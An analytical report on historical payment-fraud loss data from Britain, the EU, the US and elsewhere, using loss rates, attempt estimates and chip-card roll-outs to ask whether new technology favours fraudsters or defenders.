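# What historical fraud losses show about whether new technology favours attackers or defenders

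## What fraud loss data record and what an offence–defence balance means

Payment fraud is theft in which a criminal uses someone's card or bank account without permission, or tricks the account holder into sending money. Banks refund much of what their customers lose, so they have good reason to track the losses. In several countries, trade bodies, central banks and police forces have published yearly totals for a long time, and few other kinds of deception have a comparable record.

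Payment technology changed several times over the years in which fraud losses were recorded. Cards gained chips, shopping and banking moved online, and transfers that once took days now arrive in seconds. Each change gave banks new ways to protect money and criminals new ways to reach it. The loss figures therefore bear on whether attackers or defenders gain more when both get a new tool. AI has made that question pressing because it can write convincing emails and copy voices.

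### How money moves and where a thief gets in

The payments industry calls a card payment a "pull" payment because the seller collects the money. The buyer taps a card or types its number into a website. The shop's terminal or site sends a request to the shop's bank, the acquirer, which forwards it over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the buyer the card. The issuer checks the card's details and the balance, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment within a second or two. The banks settle up later, often after a day or more, and the buyer can still dispute the charge for weeks.

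By contrast, a bank transfer is a "push" payment. The payer logs in and enters the payee's account details and an amount, and the payer's bank takes the money from the account and sends it through a clearing system to the payee's bank. The payee never handles the payer's credentials, which removes one opportunity for theft, but the payer has no card network to appeal to if the payee turns out to be a fraudster. An instant payment is completed within seconds and is hard to reverse.

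The most common method of card fraud is to steal the card's details, through a data breach at a retailer or a fake bank message, and use them to buy things. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, puts this card-not-present fraud (online, by phone or by post) at £423.5 million in 2025, about 71% of all card fraud. An older method is to copy the card itself. The thief fixes a skimming device to a cash machine's card slot to record the magnetic stripe, films the PIN with a hidden camera, and writes the data onto a fake card, which works wherever machines still accept stripes. Chip cards, also called EMV cards after their technical standard, produce a new code for each transaction, so copied data are useless at a chip terminal. Counterfeit fraud on British cards came to only £4.7 million in 2025.

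A criminal with enough personal information can also impersonate the customer and take over an account. British banks lost £37.8 million to takeovers of card accounts in 2025 and £104.4 million to intruders in online, mobile and telephone banking. Or the criminal can trick the customer into logging in with the right password, from the usual phone, and sending the money.

Thieves still have to turn the proceeds into something they can spend, and defenders can stop them at this stage too. Money stolen by bank transfer usually passes through the accounts of "money mules", people who lend or sell the use of their bank account. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded the disruption of 12,438 mules in 2025. Card thieves advertise goods on a fake social media page, take a customer's order and money, and buy the item from a real retailer with stolen card details. The customer gets the goods and suspects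 nothing. A card number is useless to thieves if the issuer cancels it in time, so the same unit looks for stolen numbers and passes them back to the banks. It passed back 2.77 million in 2025.

### Unauthorised and authorised fraud

Statisticians classify most payment fraud by who gave the order to pay. Fraud is unauthorised if a criminal made the payment without the account holder's consent, for example by buying a laptop with a card number stolen from a hacked shop. It is authorised if the account holder was deceived into ordering the payment. For example, a couple buying a house might receive an email that appears to come from their solicitor, with new account details for the deposit, and send the money to a criminal. Authorised fraud is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud in Britain and manipulation of the payer in EU statistics.

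British banks recorded 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million, and 248,070 cases of authorised fraud, with losses of £576.4 million. The average loss was about £184 per unauthorised case and about £2,320 per authorised case.

Unauthorised fraud can also involve deceiving the victim. Criminals now talk cardholders into giving up the one-time passcode that protects an online purchase, then use it to approve a payment or load the card into a digital wallet. UK Finance counts these cases as unauthorised because the criminal makes the payment, so measuring deception by APP fraud alone misses them. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) accept, in a footnote to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, that a payment which passed the security checks is not automatically one that the customer authorised. Legal opinion on this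 point has changed since the EBA wrote its reporting rules in 2018.

### Who does the counting

Banks' trade bodies are closest to the events. UK Finance collects its figures directly from its members and reports gross losses, which include money the bank later recovered. It counts cases by card or account, so one person with two defrauded cards counts as two cases, and it leaves out failed attempts. Its comparable figures for authorised fraud go back only to 2020. Not every payment firm takes part, and the 35 that supplied the 2025 data did not include Revolut, one of the best-known payment apps in Britain. UK Finance is also a lobby group, and it uses the report containing these figures to argue that technology and telecoms companies should help pay for fraud. That is no reason to distrust the arithmetic, but it makes the tables a better starting point than the foreword.

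Central banks and regulators can compel firms to provide data. EU law requires banks and other payment firms to report fraud on transfers, direct debits, cards, cash withdrawals and e-money (prepaid electronic balances), in most cases twice a year. They must also report the total value of those payments, which is needed to calculate a loss rate. However, every country in the data has reported fully only since the first half of 2022. Some firms still put frauds in the wrong category, and the EBA and ECB revise old figures often enough that they warn against comparing one edition with the next. Reporting rules can also affect the count. Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud for 2024, probably because payment firms don't have to find out whether a customer who asked for a refund had suffered a fraud.

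Police and consumer agencies rely on victims' reports. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints through a website, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts that year's total at 1,008,597. Complaints can capture losses that bank statistics may not, such as cryptocurrency sent to a fake investment platform. They are poor evidence on ordinary card theft, presumably because American victims report it to their bank and not to the FBI. An IC3 brochure lists $282 million of losses to credit card and cheque fraud for 2025, while British banks, in a country with about a fifth of America's population, recorded £594.9 million on cards alone.

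The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, runs its own complaint system. According to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, investment scams were the largest category of losses in the Commission's 2025 figures, at $7.9 billion. IC3 recorded $8.6 billion for the same crime. Some victims may have reported to both agencies, so adding the two figures could count some losses twice. Many victims report to neither.

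### The offence–defence balance

None of these series records what the criminals spent, or what the banks spent to keep them out. This matters because the offence–defence balance compares the harm attackers can do for a given effort with the effort defenders need to prevent it.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces the idea of an offence–defence balance to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 used it to think about when conflict is likely. When attacking takes fewer resources than defending, a frightened state has reason to strike first; when defending takes fewer, it can protect itself without threatening others. By an old rule of thumb, an invader needs three soldiers for each defender. But people have misjudged the balance badly. European leaders before 1914 had watched Bismarck win quick wars by attacking and expected the next war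 to go the same way, but it led to four years of trench warfare.

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, responded to critics who called the offence–defence balance too vague to measure. They defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio favours the defender.

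Writers on computer security then borrowed the concept, and many of them concluded that attackers have the advantage, since an attacker needs only one hole and a defender has to close them all. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University disputes this in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017). Slayton compares each side's benefits minus its costs, and estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Breaking into a network is cheap, but sabotaging a machine takes engineers' unwritten knowledge. Slayton concludes that one can speak of a balance only for a particular operation between particular opponents. The same applies to payments, where chips in cards may stop counterfeiters without affecting telephone con artists. There is therefore no single answer to whether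 technology favours fraudsters, but there may be one to whether chips favoured defenders against counterfeiting in shops.

Lohn adds that people use "offence–defence balance" to mean several different things, and doubts that one definition could cover them all. For fraud, it helps to distinguish three meanings: cost, total harm, and harm as a share of activity.

Comparing the cost of attacking with the cost of defending is the interpretation closest to the original meaning of the offence–defence balance, but it is also the hardest to measure. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million, and fraud gangs do not publish their accounts.

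Total harm is the sum stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms become less likely and less severe as the balance moves towards defence, and the opposite happens as it moves towards offence. The total reflects the burden on victims and police budgets, but it also rises when people make more payments, even if each payment is as safe as before.

Measuring harm as a share of activity corrects for that. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, gives the example of a town of 1,000 people that has 100 violent crimes a year and a city of 100,000 that has 1,000. The city has ten times the crime, but a resident's risk is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 in the town. Jardine applied the same correction to cybercrime figures from 2008 to 2014, and in every comparison the corrected trend was better than the trend in the raw counts.

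The matching figure for payments is the fraud loss rate, the value of fraud divided by the value of all payments of that kind, often given in basis points (one basis point is 0.01%, or £1 in every £10,000). Total losses and loss rates can lead to opposite conclusions. In the EU and its close neighbours in 2024, transfers looked worse on total losses, with fraudsters taking €2.5 billion through bank transfers and €1.3 billion through cards. But the loss rate was about 0.001% for transfers and 0.033% for cards, so a euro spent by card was about thirty times as likely to be lost to fraud. The average transfer was €5,370 because companies pay their suppliers that way, and these large payments make the loss rate for transfers look very low.

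A loss rate also reflects the efforts of both attackers and defenders. A steady rate may mean that nothing has changed, or that banks have doubled their spending and their customers now type in a passcode for every purchase. In the second case, the balance has moved towards the attackers, but the loss rate doesn't show it. The loss rate is still the best continuous evidence there is, but judging the balance also requires knowing what defenders were doing at the time.

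### The question and the technologies

The loss rate is r = F/V, where F is the value of fraud and V is the value of payments. It rises when fraud grows faster than payments and falls when payments grow faster. When a technology spreads to both attackers and defenders, does r rise, fall, or rise and then fall?

A lasting rise in fraud losses would suggest that the technology helps fraudsters more than defenders, and a lasting fall would suggest the opposite. A rise followed by a fall would fit a pattern in which criminals adapt first and banks catch up. This resembles a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, summarised in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), in which extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Murphy and Stone object that defenders catch up only if they invest, and many organisations do not. The same objection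 applies to banks.

The technologies to examine, with their dates, are these:

- Chip cards: British shops moved to chip and PIN between 2003 and 2006. American shops followed in numbers around October 2015, when the card networks moved the cost of counterfeit fraud onto whichever party had not adopted chips.
- Online card shopping: it began in the mid-1990s. The EU's rule on strong customer authentication, which demands two independent proofs of identity for many electronic payments, came into force in stages from September 2019.
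- Online and mobile banking: banks offered accounts through a web browser from the late 1990s and through phone apps from about 2010.
- Instant payments: Britain's Faster Payments service opened in May 2008 and the euro equivalent in November 2017. Since 9 October 2025 most payment firms in the euro area have had to be able to send them.
- Generative AI: the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the usual starting point.

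Fraud data are largely missing for the first years of some payment systems, when a rise and fall in losses would be easiest to see. Britain's comparable figures for authorised fraud start twelve years after Faster Payments launched, and the EU's full series starts more than four years after instant euro transfers began.

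## Choosing a measure: total losses, loss rates, cases and blocked attempts

British card fraud figures go back to 1991, before chip cards, online shopping and mobile banking, and whether they appear to favour attackers or defenders depends on the measure. Annual losses on British cards rose from about £165 million in 1991 to £594.9 million in 2025, which suggests that fraudsters gained. But the share of card spending lost to fraud fell by more than four-fifths over the same period, which suggests that banks gained. Both figures are accurate because card spending grew much faster than fraud losses, so an analyst has to consider what each measure leaves out.

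### Losses and loss rates since 1991

Michael Levi, a criminologist at Cardiff University, studied card fraud prevention for the Home Office at the start of the 1990s, just after losses had risen steeply. Levi and Handley (2002), in *Criminal Justice and the Future of Payment Card Fraud*, report that banks and shops then brought in new controls, and losses halved to just over £83 million in 1995, even though people were using their cards more.

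Levi and Handley give most of the credit to online authorisation and "hot-card files", which both shorten the time a thief can use a stolen card. Before online authorisation became common, a shop could accept many small card payments without checking with the card's issuer, so a thief could keep buying with a stolen card until it expired or a shop assistant grew suspicious. With online authorisation, the terminal checks with the issuer while the customer waits, and the issuer can refuse a card that its owner has reported missing. A hot-card file is a list of lost and stolen card numbers that shops can check, which helps with payments that never reach the issuer.

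Losses then rose every year from 1995 and were close to £300 million in 2000. But card spending was growing too. Losses fell as a share of spending for most of the decade, from 0.329% in 1991, before rising to 0.145% over the last two years. So for a few years in the middle of the decade, total losses rose while losses per pound spent fell.

For later years, UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2019* gives losses of 12.4p per £100 spent in 2008, 5.9p in 2011 and 8.4p in 2018 (1p per £100 is one basis point). UK Finance's figure for 2025 is 5.7p.

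| Year | Card losses | In 2025 prices | Lost per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | £165m | about £380m | 32.9p |
| 2000 | nearly £300m | about £570m | 14.5p |
| 2011 | £341.0m | about £510m | 5.9p |
| 2018 | £671.4m | about £880m | 8.4p |
| 2025 | £594.9m | £594.9m | 5.7p |

The third column adjusts for inflation. British consumer prices were about 2.3 times as high in 2025 as in 1991, and about 1.9 times as high as in 2000. After this adjustment, card losses in 2025 were a little over 50% higher than in 1991, about the same as in 2000, and a third lower than in 2018. Most of the apparent growth since 2000 is inflation. The loss rate needs no adjustment because inflation raises both fraud and spending.

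Card spending, calculated by dividing losses by the loss rate, also grew, from about £50 billion in 1991 to a little over £1 trillion in 2025. That is about a twentyfold increase, while losses grew less than fourfold. Nearly all of the fall in the loss rate came before 2012. The rate rose and then fell again after 2011, and in 2025 it was almost the same as in 2011.

The choice of starting year can turn a fall in the loss rate into a rise. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, compares the British rate of 7.0 basis points in 2017 with 7.4 in 2010 and finds a fall of about 5%. Starting from 2011 would give a rise of 19%.

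A loss rate can also fall without any payment becoming safer. In 2000, by Levi and Handley's figures, fraud took 20p of every £100 spent on credit cards and 10p of every £100 spent on debit cards, and debit card use was growing about twice as fast as credit card use. If people split £100 evenly between the two, the combined loss is 15p. If they move to £75 on debit and £25 on credit, it drops to 12.5p, though the loss rate on each kind of card is unchanged. Paying for groceries and bus fares by card instead of cash probably had a similar effect.

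The national average also hides large differences between banks. The credit card issuer with the most fraud per card had about twenty-one times as much as the issuer with the least. Levi and Handley attribute this partly to the customers the banks chose and partly to which cards criminals thought were easy to abuse. A bank's own loss rate could have risen sharply during the 1990s while the national rate was falling.

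### Splitting a loss into attempts, success and take

Neither total losses nor the loss rate can distinguish criminals who tried less from criminals who failed more. A simple identity separates the two:

L = A × s × t

Total fraud loss is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average take from a successful attempt. Different technologies affect different factors. Cheap bulk email raises the number of attempts, a passcode lowers the share that succeed, and software that notices odd spending after the second purchase lowers the average take.

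British banks report the value of the fraud they prevented as well as the value lost, and adding the two gives the total criminals tried to steal. In 2016 banks prevented £1,387.6 million of unauthorised fraud on cards, cheques and remote banking and lost £768.8 million, so criminals tried to steal about £2.16 billion. In 2025 banks prevented £1,680.9 million and lost £703.4 million, a total of about £2.38 billion. The share of the attempted value that criminals succeeded in stealing fell from about 36% to 29.5%.

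The identity also requires the number of attempts, but the published case counts cover only successful ones, 1.86 million in 2016 and 3.81 million in 2025. If blocked attempts were on average the same size as successful ones, dividing the number of cases by the success share gives the number of attempts. The following breakdown uses that assumption.

| Unauthorised fraud | 2016 | 2025 | Multiplied by |
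|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (estimated) | 5.2 million | 12.9 million | 2.48 |
| Share that succeeded | 35.7% | 29.5% | 0.827 |
| Average take | £414 | £184 | 0.446 |
| Total loss | £768.8m | £703.4m | 0.915 |

On this estimate, criminals made about two and a half times as many attempts and ended up with 8.5% less money, or about a third less after inflation. If blocked attempts were twice as large as successful ones, the estimates would be 3.5 million and 8.4 million attempts, still about a 2.4-fold increase. The growth estimate would be wrong if the relative size of blocked attempts changed over the period, for instance because banks started to log large numbers of the tiny payments that thieves make to test stolen card numbers.

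The average loss per card fraud case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which largely offset a rise in cases from 1.39 million to 3.78 million. UK Finance attributes the smaller average to issuers catching fraud sooner and to one-time passcodes, which limit what criminals can take. The average loss in online, telephone and postal cases also fell, from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so the shift of fraud online isn't the only reason.

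Whether this counts as a gain for defenders depends on how much effort each attempt takes. If an attempt took criminals as much effort in 2025 as in 2016, they were working two and a half times as hard for less money, and the balance moved strongly towards defence. But software can make many more attempts with almost no extra effort. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company that sponsored UK Finance's *Fraud* (2021), wrote in its foreword that attacks on its clients fell overall in 2020 while automated attacks, which fraudsters use to test stolen identities, became more common. The trend is clearly bad for cardholders. Almost all get their money back, but about twice as many as in 2016 have to report a fraud and replace a card.

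The result also depends on which years are compared. The share of attempted value that criminals succeeded in stealing was 31% in 2019, 38% in 2022 and 29.5% in 2025, so a comparison of 2016 with 2022 would show the share rising. Cheques caused some of the swing. In 2019 banks reported stopping £550.8 million of cheque fraud, two and a half times as much as the year before, which raised total prevention by about 10% even though prevention fell for both cards and remote banking. The share for cards alone was steadier, at 38.5% in 2016, 36.3% in 2022 and 30.9% in 2025, and more than half of the decline came after 2023.

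### Errors in the counts

Prevented fraud is the least reliable number in the calculation, since banks estimate it themselves and outsiders cannot check it. Suppose a thief tries to buy a £900 phone with a stolen card, is declined, and then tries £600 and £200. The bank could record £900 of prevented fraud, or £1,700, or everything left on the card's credit limit. If it counts every retry, each one it declines raises its success rate. A bank may also record a genuine purchase as prevented fraud if it declines the payment and the customer gives up. Banks also have an interest in a high figure, since their trade body, UK Finance, uses it in lobbying.

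Companies that sell fraud detection count attempts differently. BioCatch, which monitors how people type and swipe in banking apps, saw scam attempts rise by 62% in 2025 at nine British institutions. In the same year the number of successful authorised frauds, in which victims make the payments themselves, rose by 7%. The difference could mean that banks became much better at stopping scams, or that BioCatch became better at noticing them. UK Finance publishes no total for prevented authorised fraud, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for these payments.

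Published losses are gross, so they overstate what criminals kept, and they show little about who bore the loss. Banks and card companies refund customers in more than 98% of unauthorised cases, and in some online sales the bank passes the cost on to the shop. A few of the reported victims are dishonest. Levi and Handley warned in 2002 that promising cardholders full protection online might tempt some to deny purchases they had made, and customers were already disputing a large share of internet payments.

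For card fraud, unreported cases are less of a problem than police records suggest. Police recorded 170,100 cheque and credit card frauds in the year to September 2000, but Levi and Handley say the great majority of cases were never reported to them, because banks saw little prospect of an investigation. Cardholders do tell their bank, though, because they want a refund. Bell (2020), writing for the Office for National Statistics, reported results from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of adults about crimes they have experienced. The survey implied 3.7 million frauds in the year to March 2020, of which 2.47 million involved bank and credit accounts. UK Finance counted 2.79 million unauthorised cases across the United Kingdom in 2019. The two sources use different units and cover different areas, but their figures are close enough to suggest that banks don't miss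 a large amount of card fraud.

Surveys measure the number of fraud victims much more reliably than the money lost. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Most people lose nothing to fraud and a few lose a great deal, so an estimate of total losses can depend on one or two unchecked answers. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling up to a population of 200 million adds $10 billion to the national total because of that answer, but only 0.1 percentage points to the estimated share of people who were defrauded. Memory also introduces error. In a survey for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, PSR (2025), one group of respondents were people who said they had fallen for an authorised fraud at any time in a five-year period.

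Bank statistics avoid this difficulty but change after publication. In its first figures for 2024, UK Finance (2025) reported 3.13 million cases of unauthorised fraud, up 14% on the year before, and losses of £722 million. The 2026 edition gives 3.44 million cases for the same year, up 26%, and losses of £744.2 million. The revision had a larger effect on authorised fraud, where a 20% fall in cases and a 2% fall in losses became flat cases and a 5% rise in losses. UK Finance attributes revisions in general to corrections and additional information. Comparing the old 2024 case count with the new 2025 one would give a 22% rise in unauthorised cases, double the 11% in the revised series. As with the EU figures, it is safer to take every year from the same edition, provided that edition is right.

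### A loss-rate table that is a year out

The 2026 edition contains an error of its own. Its table of card fraud as a share of spending appears to be one year out from 2016 to 2019, as a comparison with earlier publications reveals:

| Year | 2026 edition, per £100 | Earlier publications, per £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.4p | 8.3p |
| 2017 | 8.3p | 7.0p |
| 2018 | 7.0p | 8.4p |
| 2019 | 8.4p | 7.5p |

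The earlier values for 2016 to 2018 come from *Fraud the Facts 2019*, and King's paper, which uses UK Finance's 2018 figures, has the same 7.0 for 2017. The 2019 value is in Payments Industry Intelligence's *Focus on card fraud*, which quotes UK Finance's 2020 edition, but it is missing from the 2026 table. The 2021 edition already has the same error, so someone probably moved the year labels around then and later editions copied the result.

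The correct loss rate for 2018 is 8.4p per £100 of spending, not the 7.0p in the 2026 table. *Fraud the Facts 2019* puts total card spending in 2018 at £800 billion, and losses that year were £671.4 million, or 0.084% of spending. A rate of 7.0p would require spending of about £960 billion. The rows from 2020 onwards look sound. The 2020 rate of 7.6p implies spending of about £756 billion, down from about £827 billion in 2019, as one would expect in a year of lockdowns.

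The error matters because the European rule on strong customer authentication began to take effect in September 2019. With the correct value for 2019, the loss rate rises slightly between 2019 and 2020, from 7.5p to 7.6p. The 2026 table instead shows a 10% fall, which looks like an early success for the rule.

Even with the right years, a loss rate depends on an estimate of total spending. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* uses the same £594.9 million of losses for 2025 as UK Finance, but gives a rate of 4.61 basis points, up from 4.51 in 2024. UK Finance's rate is 5.7, down from 6.0. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, must be dividing by a larger total, about £1.29 trillion compared with UK Finance's £1.04 trillion. It may be using a different source. According to Credit Connect's *UK reduces card fraud losses by £52 million*,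 an earlier edition of FICO's European fraud map combined UK Finance's data with figures from Euromonitor, a market research company. FICO also writes that spending rose in 2025, but its own rates imply a fall of nearly 2%. UK Finance's rates are better to use because they imply that card spending rose. Still, a change of a few tenths of a basis point in one year is too small to show whether attackers or defenders are winning.

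### The cost of defence

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson and colleagues, including Levi, showed how to account for what defenders spend, which loss figures omit. They separately counted what criminals earn, what victims lose directly, indirect losses (such as business that banks lose when customers stop trusting online services) and the cost of defence. Spam would look like a minor problem if measured only by the spammers' income. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion worldwide.

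When Anderson and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), they found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of payments, the same pattern of rising total and falling rate as in the British card data. They did not take the lower share as proof that defence was good value, and argued for spending less on precautions such as antivirus software and more on responding to crime, including catching criminals.

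The British card series gives a rough idea of how large a rise in prevention costs would offset the fall in fraud losses. Losses fell from 32.9p per £100 spent in 1991 to 5.7p in 2025, a drop of 27.2p, worth about £2.8 billion a year at 2025 spending levels. If the cost of preventing card fraud has risen by more than 27.2p per £100 spent since 1991, fraud and its prevention together now take a larger share of card spending than they did then.

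Some of that cost falls on customers as lost time, which doesn't appear in banks' accounts. British cardholders made 5.9 billion genuine remote purchases in 2018. If a quarter of them needed a passcode that took twenty seconds to enter, customers would spend about 8 million hours a year entering passcodes. At £15 an hour that is about £120 million, a fifth of all card losses in 2025 but less than a twentieth of the £2.8 billion. The rest would have to come from detection software, fraud teams, new terminals and genuine sales that banks declined by mistake.

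## Testing whether a defence worked: chip cards in four countries

Fraud per pound spent on British cards has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1991, but the fall does not show which defence caused it. Chip cards make a good test because countries adopted them at different times and to different degrees. All French banks were issuing them by 1994. Britain switched between 2003 and 2006, and Australia began in 2008. The United States began switching on a large scale in 2015 but kept the old technology in use. If chips work, counterfeit fraud should fall after each switch, and furthest where the switch was most complete.

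### What a chip adds to a stripe, and a PIN to a chip

A magnetic stripe holds the account number, the cardholder's name, the expiry date and a short verification code. When someone swipes the card, the issuer checks that this code matches the account number and expiry date (Sullivan, *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, 2013).

The issuer calculates the code in advance from a secret key, K, and the card's details:

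code = f(K, account number, expiry date)

A thief who guesses a card number cannot work out its code without the key. But the code is the same for every purchase, so a thief with access to the card can use a device that reads and writes stripes to copy the data onto another card, such as a gift card. The issuer then receives exactly what the real card would have sent.

A chip adds one more input, a number n that changes with each purchase:

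code = f(K, account number, expiry date, n)

The chip stores the key and uses it to calculate a new code for each purchase. The issuer has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. It also checks that it has not received the code before. If a thief records the exchange and reuses the code, the issuer will refuse it, and the thief cannot calculate the next code without the key, which stays inside the chip.

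Early French chip cards did not have this protection. They gave terminals the same data every time, and fraudsters learned to reprogram cards so that some purchases went through with any PIN. These were known as "Yes" cards. Between 2005 and 2008, French banks replaced the design with one that uses changing codes, and counterfeit fraud fell substantially in 2006.

A valid code shows that the card is genuine, but a thief may be using it, so the PIN checks the person. PINs also work without chips. Sullivan estimates that in 2009 fraud losses on American debit cards, which then had only magnetic stripes, were 3.2 basis points on PIN purchases and 12.7 on signed ones. Thieves steal PINs by watching customers type, hiding cameras above keypads or tampering with terminals. Neither the chip nor the PIN protects a card number that a criminal types into a website.

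### Britain: losses peaked after the roll-out

Counterfeit losses dipped in 2005 and 2006, as the British roll-out was ending, but rose to £169.8 million in 2008, three-quarters more than the £97 million of 2005. Anyone comparing 2005 with 2008 would have concluded that chips had made counterfeiting worse.

The new cards still had magnetic stripes so that they would work in older machines. Criminals copied the stripes and used the fake cards where shops and cash machines had no chip readers, mostly abroad. Losses began to fall in 2009, once enough terminals on the European mainland could read chips.

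| Year | Counterfeit | Lost or stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | £47.6m | £44.2m |
| 2012 | £42.1m | £55.2m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £96.3m |
| 2019 | £12.8m | £94.8m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £109.8m |

Counterfeit losses then changed little until 2016 and 2017, when they fell sharply again. King presumes that the spread of chip cards abroad, particularly in the United States, had left fewer places to use a copied card. The timing of both falls is good evidence that chips reduced counterfeit fraud, because Britain had finished its own roll-out years earlier, while fewer foreign machines accepted a copied stripe in 2009 and after 2015. Closed borders may explain some of the drop to £4.7 million in 2021, but losses stayed at or below that level when travel resumed. In 2025 they were 97% lower than at the 2008 peak.

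Switching to chip and PIN cost £1–2 billion, according to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by computer security researchers at Cambridge. If counterfeit losses would otherwise have stayed at their peak, and chips had eliminated them immediately, the savings would have covered that cost in about six to twelve years. In practice it took longer, although reductions in fraud on stolen cards and on cards intercepted in the mail also helped.

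Losses on lost and stolen cards fell steadily after the roll-out, and the Cambridge researchers attribute this to the PIN rather than the chip. But these losses have since risen to about two and a half times their 2010 level. Most of that increase reflects growth in card spending. The losses were about 0.9 basis points of all card spending in 2010, 1.3 in 2016 and 1.1 in 2025. Banks have also relaxed the PIN requirement. They started issuing contactless cards in 2007, and a thief can use one for small purchases without knowing the PIN. UK Finance puts contactless fraud at £46.8 million in 2025, more than half of all card fraud committed in person in British shops.

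### Australia, France and the last stripe readers

Australia's shops and cash machines switched to chip cards at different times. The card networks made shops or banks that had not adopted chips pay for counterfeit fraud from April 2013 or April 2014, depending on the network, but cash machines had until 31 December 2016. According to King, counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadlines because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines. In 2017, the first full year after the cash machine deadline, it fell to its lowest level since the migration began.

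The cash machines may not have caused all of that fall. American shops were installing chip terminals in the same years, and British counterfeit losses dropped by a third in 2017 with no new deadline in Britain. Still, the earlier rise is hard to explain if upgrading the shops alone had been enough.

In the Netherlands too, criminals sought out the remaining stripe readers. The country began switching to chip cards in 2007, later than most of its neighbours. Sullivan reports that losses from skimming rose from €2.5 million in 2005 to over €35 million in 2009, fell to €20 million in 2010 and reached nearly €40 million in 2011. Successful attacks on payment terminals rose from 176 to 555 in 2011, and nearly half of them were in unattended car parks.

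France had used chip cards the longest, and by 2017 counterfeit cards made up only about 1% of fraudulent payments within the country. By 2021 counterfeit fraud in both France and Australia was around 0.1 basis points of in-person card spending.

Australia's success against counterfeiters is not visible in its total card fraud rate, which nearly doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points, mostly because of card-not-present fraud. A test of whether chips worked therefore has to measure the kind of fraud that chips can stop.

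### The United States: an early fall that did not last

The in-person fraud rate across all American cards fell from 12.2 basis points in 2015, when the card networks' new rule on liability for counterfeits took effect, to 9.3 in 2016. King, writing in 2019, thought the United States might be following Britain and France, but warned that one year of data was too little to judge by.

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, later had more years of data. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) follows debit cards, excluding prepaid cards, from 2011 to 2021. It uses reports that the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank's governing body, publishes every two years. The fraud figures in them come from large banks, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of debit spending.

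The study separates two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover run debit payments over the system they built for credit cards, which traditionally relied on a signature and rarely requires a PIN. Star, NYCE and Pulse grew out of cash machine networks and traditionally require a PIN. The industry calls the first kind "dual-message" and the second "single-message", but "no-PIN networks" and "PIN networks" are easier to remember.

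The Federal Reserve Board's reports give fraud as a share of all spending, including online spending, but testing chips requires it as a share of in-person spending. According to the Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, counterfeit fraud on the no-PIN networks in 2023 was 3.05 basis points of all spending on those networks, 38% of which was in person. Dividing 3.05 by 0.38 gives 8.0 basis points of in-person spending.

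One of the two assumptions Hayashi made to do this is that the large banks' customers split their spending between shops and websites in the same proportions as everyone else. If the true in-person share in 2023 were 45%, the rate would be 6.8 basis points, not 8.0. Such an error would affect the estimated rate in every year but distort the trend only if it changed over time.

The other assumption is that criminals used all lost and stolen cards in person. Some thieves use them online, so the lost-or-stolen rate is somewhat too high, and the growth of online shopping could explain part of its increase.

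The table shows fraud in basis points of in-person spending:

| US debit cards | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, no-PIN networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, PIN networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen, no-PIN networks | 1.6 | n/a | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen, PIN networks | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The counterfeit rate on the no-PIN networks fell by more than a quarter in two years, but the entire decline had been reversed by 2021. On the PIN networks, the rate rose at first and then more than halved. Lost-or-stolen fraud nearly tripled on the no-PIN networks between 2015 and 2021. Even the lower American counterfeit rates were far above the 0.1 basis points in Australia and France.

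The 2023 column comes from an update that Hayashi published through the Kansas City Fed in February 2026, which shows both counterfeit trends reversing. It reports a fall of 0.9 basis points on the no-PIN networks since 2021, which implies a 2021 rate of 8.9, so Hayashi seems to have revised the earlier 9.1 slightly. Total in-person fraud was still higher than abroad, at 14.2 basis points on the no-PIN networks and 5.1 on the PIN networks, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area.

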